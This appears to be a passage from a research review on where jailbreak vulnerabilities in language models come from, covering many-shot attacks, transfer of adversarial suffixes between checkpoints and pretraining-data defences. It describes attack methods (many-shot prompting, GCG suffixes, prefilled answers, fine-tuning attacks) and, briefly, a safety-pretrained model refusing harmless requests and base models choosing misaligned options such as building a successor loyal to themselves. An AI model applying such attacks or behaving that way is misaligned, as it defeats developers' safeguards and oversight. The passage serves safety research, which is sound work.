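$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Suppose the bad component has a prior weight of one in a million and β is 1, so that each sentence multiplies its odds by e, about 2.72. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so 14 sentences make the bad component about as likely as the good one.

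| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Its share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.022 | 2% |
| 13 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 14 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 16 | 8.9 | 90% |
| 18 | 66 | 98.5% |

With ε at 0.1, the full formula gives 17.5, so 18 sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 7 more. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds about 5.

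### Do tuned models behave like this?

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the theorem depends on its other conditions. In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues apply the result to any behaviour with a finite probability, "within the limits of this framework". Those limits exclude, for example, a model that writes a bad sentence 1% of the time whatever came before. Bad behaviour has a positive probability in this model, but no prompt can make it more likely. The model has no component that always behaves badly, because such a component, with weight w, would give n bad sentences in a row a probability of at least w. The model gives them a probability of $0.01^n$, which eventually falls below any fixed w. The theorem therefore applies to models that contain a persistent bad character, and whether tuned models do is an empirical question.

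Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to express disagreeable attitudes and used it as the bad component. As they gave the original chat model longer text from this copy, the original's behaviour changed and its predictions converged on the copy's. They estimated that the components would reach equal weight after about three sentences, close to where the behaviour changed.

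The check on distinguishability is less convincing. It used the same chat model as the good component, and that model's predictions stayed far from the copy's. The gap closed in the first experiment but not in the second, perhaps because of differences in prompt format. The behaviours were also attitudes such as disagreeableness, which are quite different from complying with a harmful request.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the mixture idea on Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They fitted a curve that separates a behaviour's prior weight from how well the model knows it. Tuning had lowered the prior weight of harmful answers, but with enough examples the harmful behaviour still became dominant. This directly supports the inheritance hypothesis, since the base model already had the behaviour and tuning only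 made it rarer. But curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the data about equally well, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

In real models, each extra example also seems to count for less than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, modelled the log-odds of a persona after N examples as

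$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + g\,N^{1-d} + s\,m$$

where b is the prior log-odds, m is the strength of any steering towards the persona, and g, d and s are fitted constants. In Wolf and colleagues' basic theorem d would be 0, so that every example counts equally. (They also treat a case in which the evidence weakens with length.) If d were 0.5 and g were 1, a prior of one in a million would take about 191 examples to overcome instead of 14, which is closer to the hundreds that many-shot jailbreaking can need.

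For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the number of examples at which the model switched persona correlated at 0.97 with the formula's prediction. Steering worked like a change in the prior. If that holds for refusals, steering a model away from a bad persona would increase the number of examples an attacker needs, but the evidence would build up just as fast. However, Bigelow and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions about personality, and models could respond differently to harmful requests.

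Other results don't fit any simple count of evidence. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than content. Harmless examples, and even meaningless text, weakened refusals about as much as harmful examples did, and often more in the Llama models, although harmless text should give no support to a bad component. Attack success also rose, fell and rose again as prompts got longer, whereas a mixture should produce a steady rise.

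These prompts combined the filler with an instruction meant to get around refusals, so their effect can't be attributed to the filler alone. Long prompts may be another kind of input that safety tuning covers poorly, which would make this a case of mismatched generalization.

A short warning can also counteract many harmful examples. When Anil and colleagues put cautionary text before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples, the success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start instead lowered it only to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that adds just one safe example, based on the view that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning. If each example carried similar weight, one safe example could cancel only about one harmful example.

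### Can tuning remove the bad component?

Ordinary tuning is unlikely to remove a rare component entirely because, as with harmful openings, reinforcement learning can't penalise what the model almost never writes. To remove it, developers need training prompts that bring the component out.

Small-scale experiments suggest that enough tuning can erode a component. Arora and colleagues trained small models on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning mostly changed the prior weights. With more, the models also became worse at predicting text from the other four sources, which means the components themselves were eroding. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. DPO changed the models' knowledge of the sources more than SFT did, but it also damaged their knowledge of the favoured source.

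Tuning can change what a model writes after bad text, so a developer may not need to erase anything. Ackerman and Panickssery's training prompts show an assistant misbehaving many times and then responding properly. A model that learns this can still detect the bad pattern but no longer continues it. In the theorem's terms, the model has no component that behaves badly after every prompt, so the guarantee no longer applies, at least for prompts of the lengths used in training.

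Tuning could also create a vulnerability by making the bad component easier to bring out. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β, which measures how distinct that component is, was about five times larger in the chat version of Llama 2 than in the pretrained version. They conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct. A fivefold rise in β would cancel a drop in prior weight from one in a hundred to one in ten billion, because an attack would need the same number of sentences before and after tuning. But if each example carried five times as much evidence after tuning, many-shot attacks should also take effect faster as examples are added, and Anil and colleagues saw little change in that slope.

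### Newer models

The many-shot measurements so far all come from models released by 2024. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for a related effect. They put eight examples of bad financial or sports advice in the prompt, then asked 64 other questions, most of them unrelated, to see whether the bad behaviour spread.

In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the advice led to misaligned responses only when it appeared as behaviour to continue. The examples had this effect about 30 percentage points more often when presented as an assistant's earlier answers than when presented as documents, where the rate was less than 1%. The gap for financial advice in Grok 4.1 was 10.9 points. Liu and colleagues also screened other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and several of these showed no gap.

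The same harmful sentences can therefore have a large effect or almost none, depending on how the prompt presents them. This is compatible with a mixture, because a well-behaved writer also quotes bad advice, so a quotation is weak evidence of which component is writing. But it means that each harmful sentence can't contribute a fixed amount of evidence. The differences between models also suggest that in-context learning doesn't have to make a model susceptible to a few bad examples, since every model in the comparison can learn from its prompt. However, Liu and colleagues measured answers to harmless questions, so a model that showed no gap here could still be jailbroken by a long many-shot prompt.

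## Whether adversarial prompts carry over between checkpoints

A prompt that jailbreaks two different models probably exploits something they have in common. The shared weakness most likely comes from the base model if the two have the same base model but different safety tuning, and from the tuning if that is all they share.

This reasoning has weak points, since some prompts work on almost any model and some models can be jailbroken by almost any prompt. Models from different developers also have overlapping training data, because base models learn from much of the same web text and many tuning datasets contain answers written by the same few chatbots.

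### The experiment that would separate the sources

One experiment would use two base models, A and B, and two safety-tuning recipes, X and Y. Applying each recipe to each base model gives four aligned models: AX, AY, BX and BY. A researcher would search for adversarial prompts on every base and aligned model, keep the ones that work, and try them on all the other models. The researcher would also need a second copy of each aligned model, made by repeating the recipe with the examples in a different order, because otherwise no two models would share both a base model and a recipe.

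| Prompts moved between | Inherited from pretraining | Created by safety tuning | In the link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of AX | Work | Work | Work |
| AX and AY (same base model) | Work | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |
| AX and BX (same recipe) | Mostly fail | Work | Mostly fail |
| AX and BY (neither in common) | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |
| A and AX (base model and its aligned version) | Work | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |
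| A and B, or A and BX | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Mostly fail |

An adversarial prompt works on a base model if it produces harmful answers more often than the plain request. "Work" and "mostly fail" are relative terms here, because two base models trained on similar text would share some weaknesses whichever hypothesis is right.

It is fairest to compare prompts from different sources on the same target, because the target's overall weakness affects them all equally. Suppose the success rate on AX is 70% for prompts found on its copy, 40% for prompts from AY, 15% for prompts from BX and 10% for prompts from BY. Compared with prompts from BY, which shares neither the base model nor the recipe with AX, sharing the base model adds 30 points, sharing the recipe adds 5, and sharing both adds 60. If their effects simply added together, sharing both would add 35 points. The other 25 depend on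 the particular combination, as the link hypothesis predicts.

Chang and colleagues' experiment with small models covers part of this design. But they used the same tuning examples throughout, so the close agreement they found between two tunings of the same base model might not survive a different recipe. (Moving steering vectors between base and chat models is a related test, but it doesn't show whether prompts carry over.)

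### Adversarial strings without safety tuning

The inheritance hypothesis requires that adversarial strings can work on a model that has only been pretrained. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) showed that they can by finding a short nonsense string that often made GPT-2, an early language model with no safety tuning, write racist text. With this string, the 117-million-parameter version produced explicitly racist statements in 63% of 100 samples. The most suggestive word in the string produced such statements only 2% of the time by itself. The same full string also produced them 58% of the time on the 345-million-parameter version.

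Neither the effect of the string nor its transfer depended on safety tuning. However, GPT-2 had no refusals to overcome, so the string only had to change the subject and tone of the text. The result also covers just one string and two models from the same family.

Wallace and colleagues could explain the transfer better in simpler models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, adding a single word to it cut accuracy from about 90% to almost zero. The largest drop on these pairs was in a model they hadn't used to find the words. The added words were strongly associated with particular answers in the training data, so all the models had learned the same misleading shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar explanation for why adversarial pictures transfer between image classifiers, but no such explanation is available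 for the GPT-2 string.

### What survives later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune released chat models for their own purposes. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned eight released models on five datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics. They found that adversarial prompts from a released model usually transferred best to the models fine-tuned from it.

All eight released models were already aligned, so each shares its pretraining, its safety tuning and the link between the two with the models later tuned from it. The closest case in the crossed experiment is moving prompts between two copies of AX, where all three hypotheses predict that the prompts will still work. The result shows that vulnerabilities survive later task tuning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

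The fine-tuning was also light, with a single pass through each dataset, and the models still refused nearly all plain harmful requests afterwards. Heavier changes might stop adversarial prompts from carrying over, but adding a round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lowered the transfer rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

Unrelated models share some of the weaknesses these prompts exploit. With Tan and colleagues' strongest method, prompts found on one released model often worked more than 60% of the time on descendants of another. In one case, prompts found on a Qwen model worked better on a descendant of a DeepSeek model than on a descendant of that Qwen model.

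One of their defences suggests that inherited vulnerabilities are also less permanent than they seem. Before fine-tuning, they reordered the units in a model's MLP layers and rescaled its attention weights without changing its outputs, so any prompt that worked on the original should have worked on the rearranged model too. After fine-tuning, though, transfer to descendants of four released models fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. Reordering units shouldn't affect how training proceeds, so the rescaling probably changed how far each training step moved different parts of the model. If so, two models that start with identical behaviour can keep or lose most of a vulnerability depending on the path fine-tuning takes.

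In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), Pandey, Simko and colleagues studied how the content of fine-tuning data affects a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets and ran three automated attacks on each resulting model.

| Fine-tuning data | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| General harmless instructions | 20.4% |
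| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Law | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests and answers, first dataset | 42.5% |
| Harmful requests and answers, second dataset | 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues emphasise the increases after training on law and cybersecurity, but these are too small to be convincing. The success rates for individual attacks move in steps of 1.25 percentage points, which suggests that each attack used 80 requests. The largest increase for either subject, 5 points on one attack, would then be only four more successful requests.

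The increases after training on harmful data are far too large to dismiss in this way. The models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so the harmful data seem to have weakened refusals without much wider damage. This shows that later training can greatly change an aligned model's vulnerability while its base model stays the same. But it is weak evidence about where jailbreak vulnerabilities originate, because a jailbreak has less to overcome in a model that has lost many of its refusals.

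### When the tuning method differs

To separate the effect of safety tuning from that of the base model, researchers need models that share a base model but differ in safety tuning. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, come close to this for Llama 2 7B. They tested adversarial suffixes on 13 open models and fine-tuned several more from the Llama 2 base model. They measured how much adding each suffix to a request increased harmful answers.

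Suffixes hardly transferred to the models with preference training for safety (those from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families). They transferred much more easily to several models tuned only with SFT. Suffixes even failed to transfer between the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, which presumably had very similar tuning.

Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on answers written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, compared with 0.0% for Llama 2 7B Chat. But a suffix search broke it within the first few steps, while Llama 2 7B Chat was much harder to break. Training on the chat model's answers had reproduced its refusals without its robustness. Both models started from the same base model, so this difference must come from the later training.

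The transfer results are at most weak evidence against the inheritance hypothesis. Suffixes found on Vicuna models worked to some extent on Guanaco 7B, which was built on the older LLaMA 1. They had no average effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, even though it has the same base model as the 7B Vicuna used in the search, so sharing a base model was evidently not enough for transfer. But Llama 2 7B Chat also resisted suffixes from every other source, so it couldn't show whether sharing a base model helps transfer at all. A less robust target would make a better test.

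Some failures to transfer are also uninformative because the suffix barely worked on the model it was found on. Suffixes found on Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, increased that model's harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues also required each suffix to work for 25 requests at once. Tan and colleagues, who searched separately for each request, had much more success against fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. The preference-trained models may therefore be better at resisting universal suffixes than suffixes tailored to one request.

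It is also unclear whether preference training itself made the difference. Llama 2's developers put far more work into safety than a small SFT dataset involves, so the amount and quality of the training could matter more than the method. OpenChat 3.5, which had no preference training for safety, also resisted transferred suffixes.

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) compared alignment methods on a wider range of attacks in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. Their seven models include SFT and DPO versions of Mistral 7B, as well as Vicuna (SFT) and Llama 2 7B Chat (SFT and RLHF), which are both built on Llama 2 7B. They tested 520 harmful requests with and without each of three elements: a safety instruction at the start, a template telling the model how to begin its answer, and an attack such as an encoding or an emotional threat.

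Attack success varied significantly with these elements of the prompt format under every alignment method, so a ranking of methods from a single format could be misleading. With 520 requests, though, even small differences can be statistically significant. The crossed experiment would need to vary the prompt format in the same way for all its models. If recipes X and Y used different chat templates, a prompt might fail to carry over because of the template, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of safety tuning.

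### Do shared representations explain transfer?

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked what models must have in common internally for prompts to carry over. They compared 20 aligned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and scored ten answers to each. A prompt's strength on a model was the average score of its answers, and the prompt counted as successful if the best answer scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

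They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest in each model, then compared the two models' lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}$$

If two models' lists typically share 60 of their 100 neighbours, the lists contain 140 different prompts in total, so the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. The measure works even if the models' activation vectors have different lengths, and because the prompts are harmless, it doesn't simply detect whether both models refuse.

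For every pair of highly similar models, a prompt's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. For less similar pairs, this was true only in some cases. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction improved fairly steadily with similarity, but there were only six such models, which make 15 pairs.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made some models more similar through distillation, which trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 refusals the student had generated. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing about 59 of the 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, as did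 new suffixes found using the student.

They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent prompts, rather than only a failure of safety training to generalise. The results don't establish which training stage causes this flaw. Models in the same family often share pretraining data, a developer and much of their tuning, so any of these could explain both their similarity and the transfer. In the distillation experiment, each student's base model stayed the same, but training on harmless answers changed which prompts carried over, so training after pretraining can change whatever representations matter for transfer.

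The comparison included only prompts that were strong on the student at the time, so the set of prompts also changed during distillation. Training on its own refusals might have made the student resist weaker jailbreaks. The remaining prompts would then be stronger on average against any model, and transfer to the teacher would appear to rise even if the two models had become no more alike. A good check would be to distil the student from a third model and see whether transfer to the original teacher rises as much.

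If shared representations cause transfer, making a model's representations less like those of other models should prevent it. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, built a defence on this idea. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among prompts in one model with the pattern in another. It is 1 when the patterns match and 0 when they are unrelated. They trained a small add-on to the defended model that lowered its CKA with a second, frozen model, usually on harmful prompts. The training objective also pushed the activations for harmful prompts along a refusal direction and kept answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

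In a test of 2,000 suffix prompts found on 20 source models, transferred attacks succeeded against five defended models at most 1.1% of the time. The largest improvement was in Mistral 7B, where success fell from 36% to 1.1%. The defensive training used only 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than 8 percentage points, and the answers remained fluent.

It is less clear that the defence works by removing what the models share. The defence also reduced the success of attacks designed directly against the defended models, in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. Those attacks don't need to transfer, so the training must have made the models harder to jailbreak more generally. Even without the other parts of the objective, pushing representations apart lowered attack success, but at full strength it also damaged ordinary answers, so it is hard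 to tell whether the attacks failed because the models were less alike or because the defended model's processing had been disrupted.

Wertheizer and colleagues' measurements also complicate the link between similarity and transfer. Within model families, similarity on harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the success of transferred suffixes. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models shared somewhat fewer vulnerabilities. Three other similarity measures showed the same reversal. This suggests that similarity within a family may partly reflect shared training history, which includes both pretraining and safety tuning. The finding doesn't directly contradict Angell and colleagues, who measured similarity on harmless prompts and tested a much wider range of jailbreaks.

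## What happens when pretraining data are changed

The most direct test of the inheritance hypothesis is to change the pretraining data while keeping the safety tuning the same. This is expensive because each change usually requires training another model from scratch. Several groups have now trained models of up to about 7 billion parameters on altered pretraining data. Most wanted to build safer models rather than find out where vulnerabilities come from, so few of their experiments change only the pretraining data and then test the model with jailbreak prompts.

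### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, describe SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5. A language model rewrote text with scores between 1 and 3 to add context. For example, it turned a page about postcards of lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. They used text with scores of 4 or 5 to create dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and "moral education" articles on why such requests are wrong.

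They also scattered a warning tag through the harmful text. SafeBeam, an optional decoding method, keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes and at each step discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The SafeLM base model completed the openings of harmful texts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for an ordinary base model. After safety tuning, both refused nearly all plain harmful requests. The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which weakens refusals. They repeated this test with different pretraining data.

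| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score 0 plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Adding the tags and SafeBeam lowered the rate to 8.4%. The later training was almost the same throughout, so pretraining data affect how well a model's refusals last. But the tests used plain requests, so they don't show whether jailbreak prompts would work less often. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble safety tuning data, so their 8.5-point contribution could come from starting safety tuning early rather than from removing an inherited weakness.

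Some of the same researchers did try jailbreak prompts in a later experiment, reported in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They began with harmless text and introduced the altered data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. All the models then had the same tuning. With ordinary decoding, the timing made no noticeable difference to the success of GCG suffixes. With SafeBeam, the models that received the altered data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were much more resistant than those that received it at the start or never.

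Introducing the data earlier also made it easier for a linear probe to separate safe from harmful text in the models' activations. So the pretraining data changed how the models represented harm, but GCG worked about as well as before unless the decoding method used what the models had learned. This is hard to reconcile with a pure inheritance hypothesis and fits the link hypothesis well. However, the comparison included no model trained on unaltered web text, and a new suffix search on each model may overcome modest differences between them.

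### Teaching a model to check what it writes

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, kept the harmful text and added judgements of it. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to judge each one. After each segment they inserted the verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. They also added an end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict. A model trained on this data learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it is harmful. One variant adds a short hint about what comes next.

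They tested the base models on harmful openings like those Maini and colleagues used. The attack success rate was 9.89% for an ordinary base model, 2.92% with these "safety reflections" and 1.01% with reflections and hints. No safety tuning had taken place, so the improvement came from pretraining. Maini and colleagues report a rate of 44% for an ordinary model with the same architecture, so only the differences within each study mean much. The reflections may mainly have taught the models to stop, rather than made them less inclined to continue harmful text.

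Li, Tang and colleagues compared tuned models whose training data included reflections in one stage, both stages or neither. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the test needed for the inheritance hypothesis. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

| Where the reflections appeared | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests | Prefilled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
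| Neither stage | 21.19% | 35.70% | 64.24% |
| Pretraining only | 22.37% | 60.15% | 65.45% |
| Tuning only | 4.89% | 7.41% | 17.68% |
| Both stages | 2.89% | 1.56% | 7.47% |

With ordinary tuning, reflections in pretraining did not help against any of the three attacks, and the model did much worse on AdvBench. When tuning also used reflections, the same pretraining data cut the remaining attack success by more than half on two of the three tests. The pretraining data therefore helped only when tuning built on it, as the link hypothesis predicts. Most of the improvement still came from tuning. Against prefilled answers, reflections in tuning alone account for 47 of the 57 points of improvement.

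The table seems to compare single pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate runs on the same data break on different prompts, so the jump to 60.15% could be a quirk of one run. The advantage of using reflections in both stages is more reliable because it also appeared in models with 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters.

Pretraining seems to help partly because it gives the model far more practice at judging text. The model trained with reflections in both pretraining and tuning recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model that had them only in tuning, although it also wrongly flagged slightly more safe responses. The spacing of the verdicts also mattered in models with 360 million parameters, where GCG on AdvBench succeeded 0.67% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 22% with one every 200. This fits the evidence that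 refusals are fragile when the protection covers only the opening of an answer.

### SafeLM under attack

Li, Tang and colleagues ran the same attacks on SafeLM. Prefilled answers worked 60.91% of the time, only slightly less often than on their ordinary model, and GCG worked 23.55% of the time on AdvBench and 24.89% on DirectHarm4. SafeLM had six times as much pretraining as the ordinary model and was tuned differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of its rewritten data. The results still show that a model can be trained on carefully rewritten text throughout pretraining and remain easy to jailbreak.

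SafeLM also refuses too much. It scored 88.66% for helpfulness on 300 ordinary requests, compared with 93.67% for the ordinary model and 96.00% for the model with reflections. It declined to write a diaper advertisement because diapers are a children's product, and it called a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan culturally inappropriate.

Maini and colleagues, by contrast, had found that safety pretraining left their models as helpful as before, or more helpful, on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Both results could be right, because Maini and colleagues compared models with nearly the same tuning, whereas Li, Tang and colleagues compared SafeLM with models tuned on other data. If both are, SafeLM's excess refusals may come mostly from its tuning. Sam and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since models that were given the altered data earlier refused slightly fewer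 ordinary requests.

Reflections also protected against later fine-tuning, but only when the developer took extra measures. Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that the developer controls the fine-tuning service, mixes about 30 of its own examples into each customer's data, and starts every answer with the marker that opens a reflection. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then raised the rate of harmful answers to 7%, compared with over 75% for SafeLM and the ordinary model. Without the added examples and the marker, the rate was 79.5%. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can leave both out, so reflections offer little protection for open models.

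### Removing the knowledge an attacker wants

A developer can also make a successful jailbreak less useful by removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data. This is different from making the jailbreak fail:

$$P(\text{useful harmful answer}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{model complies})$$

Suppose a jailbreak makes a model comply 60% of the time, and the model can answer correctly in 80% of those cases. The attacker then gets a useful answer 48% of the time. If filtering the pretraining data cuts the 80% to 10%, that falls to 6%. The model still complies 60% of the time, so the score from a judge that measures only compliance would not improve.

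O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this kind of filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to put some of these back in the last part of training. To avoid working with dangerous material, they measured the models' knowledge with questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

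On four-option questions chosen to be hard to guess, the unfiltered model scored 43.55% and the weakly filtered one 33.87%, where chance is 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored at about chance. General knowledge declined only slightly, with the unfiltered model scoring 45.70% on MMLU and the weakly filtered one 44.74%.

The filtered knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and the models still had substantially less of that knowledge than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker, but they expect good data to be hard to get. The research dataset they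 used, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering fails when the attacker supplies the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper to hand. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. (If a document is that easy to find, the attacker may not need the model much.)

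Filtering can also fail because a model infers what the filter removed. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this with small models trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects. Asking what a drug does was acceptable, but asking which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. They removed every training text that started with a harmful effect and then gave its cause. Prefilled answers still extracted the forbidden facts 30.6% of the time, because the models had learned to reverse the harmless statements. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly stopped this, but it also reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.46% to 53.89%.

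These results don't show where jailbreak vulnerabilities come from. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction or safety tuning, so they had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. The study shows that the content an attacker extracts comes from pretraining, which was not in dispute, but it doesn't explain why an aligned model outputs that content.

O'Brien and colleagues examined compliance separately in two instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues' project, one pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks and much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not from developing a general willingness to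 comply, which requires no particular facts.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

A model that has seen very little harmful text may represent harm poorly, which would make harmful behaviour harder to control later. Maini and colleagues' results suggest this, since a model trained only on harmless text did worse than one trained on everything. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea directly by adding toxic text to the pretraining data.

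They start from the fact that a network usually represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for feature i, scaled to length one, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medicine. Moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units away from medicine, which could damage the model's answers about medicine. With an overlap of 0.2, it moves them only 2 units away from medicine. Li, Chen and colleagues found that in a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled with the others as they added more examples of it.

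They then trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. Probes separated toxic from harmless text more accurately in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. The table compares the clean model with one trained on 10% toxic data and gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

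| Measure | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the base model | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Toxicity after SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Toxicity with weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Toxicity with strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| GCG success without steering | 80% | 82% |
| GCG success with strong steering | 46% | 38.5% |

Adding toxic data made the base model worse, but it also made the model's toxicity much easier to reduce. Stronger steering usually does more damage to a model's ordinary predictions. With weak steering, the model trained on toxic data was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. Under steering, the benefit of adding toxic data peaked at about 10% and then declined.

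The evidence on jailbreaks is much weaker. Without steering, GCG worked equally well on both models. With strong steering, the difference was 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance. Strong steering also worsened ordinary predictions more in the model trained on toxic data, so some attacks on that model may have failed because its writing was less coherent. Producing abusive language is also a different problem from giving dangerous help.

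This is compatible with filtering out dangerous knowledge. A developer could remove detailed text about biological weapons and keep insults and threats, which teach a model to recognise hostility but give an attacker nothing useful.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, often as villains, and a model might learn from it how an AI assistant behaves. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most text about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI chooses well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other.

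They then gave the base models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as designing a successor loyal to the model instead of its developers. Some of these questions had matching documents, and a second set had none.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
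| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to new questions. It also persisted after all four models went through the same tuning, which consisted of SFT on over 2 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the tuned ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, while the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. After tuning, the model with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which fits Li, Chen and colleagues' view that tuning can more easily correct behaviour the model has seen often.

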